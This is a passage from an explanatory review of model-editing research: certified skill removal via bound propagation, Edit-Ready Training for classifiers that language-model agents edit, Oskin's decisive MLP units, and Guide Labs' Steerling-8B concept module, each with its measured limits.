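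A standard transformer also includes exponentials and divisions, which the solver can't handle. Uddin and colleagues therefore used bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits on the output for all inputs in a region. Its proofs are always correct, but it can fail to prove a true claim. They used it to prove removal up to a radius of 0.0091. A deliberate attack first succeeded at 0.03, so the true limit is between the two.

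Replacing one token with its nearest alternative moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091, so a certificate around one prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with a word changed. The experiments also used exactly defined skills, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether a text gives dangerous help, so a solver would have no precise claim to prove.

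Finding components helped Uddin and colleagues only in the simplified transformer. There they found a circuit of one attention head and three MLP neurons, and the skill survived when they ablated only the head or only the neurons. In the standard transformer, they found no set of components that they could remove without harming the other skill, so they blocked attention at particular positions instead.

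### Rehearsing edits during training

The alternative to proving an edit's effect on an existing network is to train a network so that later edits work better. Ropinski and Kranz (2026) did this in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* for image classifiers that language-model agents edit. An agent might have to move a bird species to another class or stop the classifier from confusing two classes. The agent could change any weight but couldn't use gradients, and was limited to 20 forward tests, 30 weight readings and 8 edits.

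Their method, Edit-Ready Training, practises such edits on the classifier's last layer. Let f(x) be the vector of features the last layer receives for image x, and let d be a direction that separates the species from other images. To move the species from class y to class t, a simulated edit adds βd to the weights for t and subtracts it from those for y. The score for t then rises by

β dᵀf(x)

and the score for y falls by the same amount. Images whose features have no overlap with d keep their scores, much as keys with a leakage fraction of zero keep their values in ROME. A variant of the edit first removes what every class reads along d.

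Training adds two penalties to the usual classification error. One is high if new images of the species don't move to class t, and the other is high if predictions for other images change. Training uses the gradient of these penalties to adjust the whole network, then discards the simulated edit. Each training step processes 32 images on top of the usual 64.

Ropinski and Kranz measured success on held-out images of the target and side effects on other images. Their main score is success minus side effects. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset, task and network, the score rose from 0.63 with standard training to 0.74 with Edit-Ready Training when GPT-6 Astra was the editor, and from 0.60 to 0.72 when Claude Opus 5.5 was. The table shows the Opus scores for five of the nine combinations, with standard training first and Edit-Ready Training second.

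| Task and network | Success | Side effects | Accuracy before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a bird species, ResNet-18 | 51% → 73% | 10.1% → 10.7% | 87.5% → 91.4% |
| Relabel a bird species, vision transformer | 39% → 85% | 5.9% → 8.5% | 87.5% → 93.2% |
| Fix a confusion between two of 30 classes, ResNet-50 | 45% → 77% | 1.4% → 3.2% | 91.2% → 90.7% |
| Relabel one of 100 fine classes, ResNet-18 | 71% → 72% | 3.5% → 4.6% | 86.9% → 85.7% |
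| Fix misclassified sketches, vision transformer | 88% → 91% | 7.0% → 11.0% | 90.0% → 85.0% |

The training made difficult edits succeed more often, but it didn't make them more precise. With Opus, side effects increased in eight of the nine combinations, from an average of 4.3% to 5.7%. The gain in success was much larger, so the combined score still improved. The training also changed the accuracy of the unedited network, for better or worse depending on the dataset.

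The benefit extended to species not used in the practice edits, and to fixing confusions, which the training did not include. The form of the practice edit mattered little. Editable Neural Networks, an earlier method that uses gradient steps as its practice edits, scored 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus, and its difference from Edit-Ready Training was not statistically reliable.

None of this required the agents to predict an edit's effect, because they tested their edits and revised them. Opus's first edit lowered overall accuracy by about 10 points on average, and later edits recovered much of that loss. Accuracy still ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited networks, whichever training method Ropinski and Kranz had used. Three open-weight models showed no reliable average gain from the preparation when they did the editing, so its value depends on which model makes the edit.

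### Units that are clearly on or off

Oskin designed a language model so that edits to it would be more local. Each MLP unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Its output is either A × B, for "A and B", or A × (1 − B), for "A without B".

To push each detector's value v towards 0 or 1, training penalizes v(1 − v). If μ is the average of v, the average penalty is

μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

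A detector that is on for 10% of tokens and off for the rest has a penalty of 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, but so does a useless detector that is always off. In an early version of the model, only 2% of the MLP detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input. Requiring a minimum variance and letting each unit learn how much to behave like an ordinary neuron raised this share to 78%.

The variance requirement adds no parameters, and the learned choice adds one per unit. The 125-million-parameter model performs about as well as an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. However, Oskin trained each version only once, and the design has to be in place from the start.

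For the edit test, Oskin changed a unit's output weights to promote a chosen token, then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at positions where the unit was off. Oskin scaled the edits to have the same intended effect in both models. The 50- to 184-fold reduction in side effects mentioned earlier appeared only in the second half of the network. In the first three layers, side effects fell by a factor of 1.4.

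Much of this follows from how an MLP works. Editing a unit's output weights has almost no direct effect where the unit's activation is close to zero, but ordinary neurons are often slightly active. Side effects are measured by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a factor of 184 would correspond to a change about 14 times smaller.

The test also favours units that switch off cleanly, because it counts only the positions where they are off. The total change across all positions was 0.019 in the new model and 0.026 in the ordinary one. The new model's edits were better confined to the intended positions but not much smaller overall.

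Among the new model's units, the more decisive ones tended to have smaller side effects (rank correlation −0.56). Knowing what a unit wrote didn't help, and units whose output matched a recognizable group of words tended to have larger side effects (0.48). An editor could therefore use a unit's firing pattern to choose a safer place for an edit without knowing what the unit means.

The design also allows an edit that a single ordinary neuron can't implement. Oskin installed a detector for "king" and one for "France" in the same unit, which then responded only when both concepts were present in the context. The unit multiplies the detectors' outputs, so this behavior is guaranteed as long as each detector outputs zero when its concept is absent.

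A further training penalty discouraged units from being active together. Changing a concept meant editing a median of 562 units in the original model and one unit in the new version. Side effects stayed near 0.0001 however strong the edit was, compared with 0.002 to 0.014 in the original. Performance on ordinary text didn't get worse. But shared units may help a model combine familiar ideas in new ways, and Oskin didn't test whether that ability declined.

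### Routing predictions through named concepts

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a concept module placed between the transformer and the output layer. It rewrites the final state as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + u + ε

where kᵢ is the activation of a named concept, Kᵢ is its direction, u contains concepts the model discovered without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so concept i contributes exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) to the score of token y, where W_y is that token's output vector. If Kᵢ · W_y is 2, lowering kᵢ from 0.5 to 0 lowers the score by exactly 1.

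This guarantee covers a single change at the output layer. It doesn't ensure that the concept disappears from the text, because u, ε and other named concepts can still make the same words more likely. Training penalizes linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts, but not other kinds of overlap. Guide Labs also steers by adding a concept's direction at several earlier layers. Those changes pass through nonlinear layers before reaching the output, so the exact calculation no longer applies to the whole edit.

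In one of the company's tests, subtracting a publishing concept lowered the scores of words such as "Publisher" but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem", whose output vectors pointed the other way. The formula can reveal this side effect in advance, because multiplying the concept's direction by the output matrix identifies the affected words. The company therefore subtracts the concept's contribution only from the scores of words that the concept promotes. The unrelated words' scores then stay the same, though their probabilities can still rise when competing words become less likely.

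According to Guide Labs, the module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Training also required labels for over 33,000 concepts across more than a trillion tokens. The company compared models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, and reports a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. It also says Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The second comparison can't isolate the module's effect on performance, because the models also differed in how much training they received.

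### Does design answer the question?

Instead of trying to understand an existing network well enough to predict an edit, researchers can build one in which the effects of some edits are easy to predict. This requires extra training, which a developer planning a new model might accept, especially if the model will need many edits. Someone who has to edit an existing model, such as GPT-J or Llama 3, can't add this predictability by analyzing the weights.

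The boundary is less strict for Edit-Ready Training, whose classifiers started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Further training made them easier to edit, so an existing model might gain this property without being retrained from scratch. But this still requires gradient training of the model's weights before the edit.

These designs also make edits predictable in different senses. Edit-Ready Training makes edits more likely to succeed but doesn't predict the result of a particular edit. Oskin's units make some side effects small for a known reason, and the firing pattern gives a rough ranking of where they will be smallest. Guide Labs' module allows one step to be calculated exactly. None of the three designs would guarantee that a skill is absent on every prompt.
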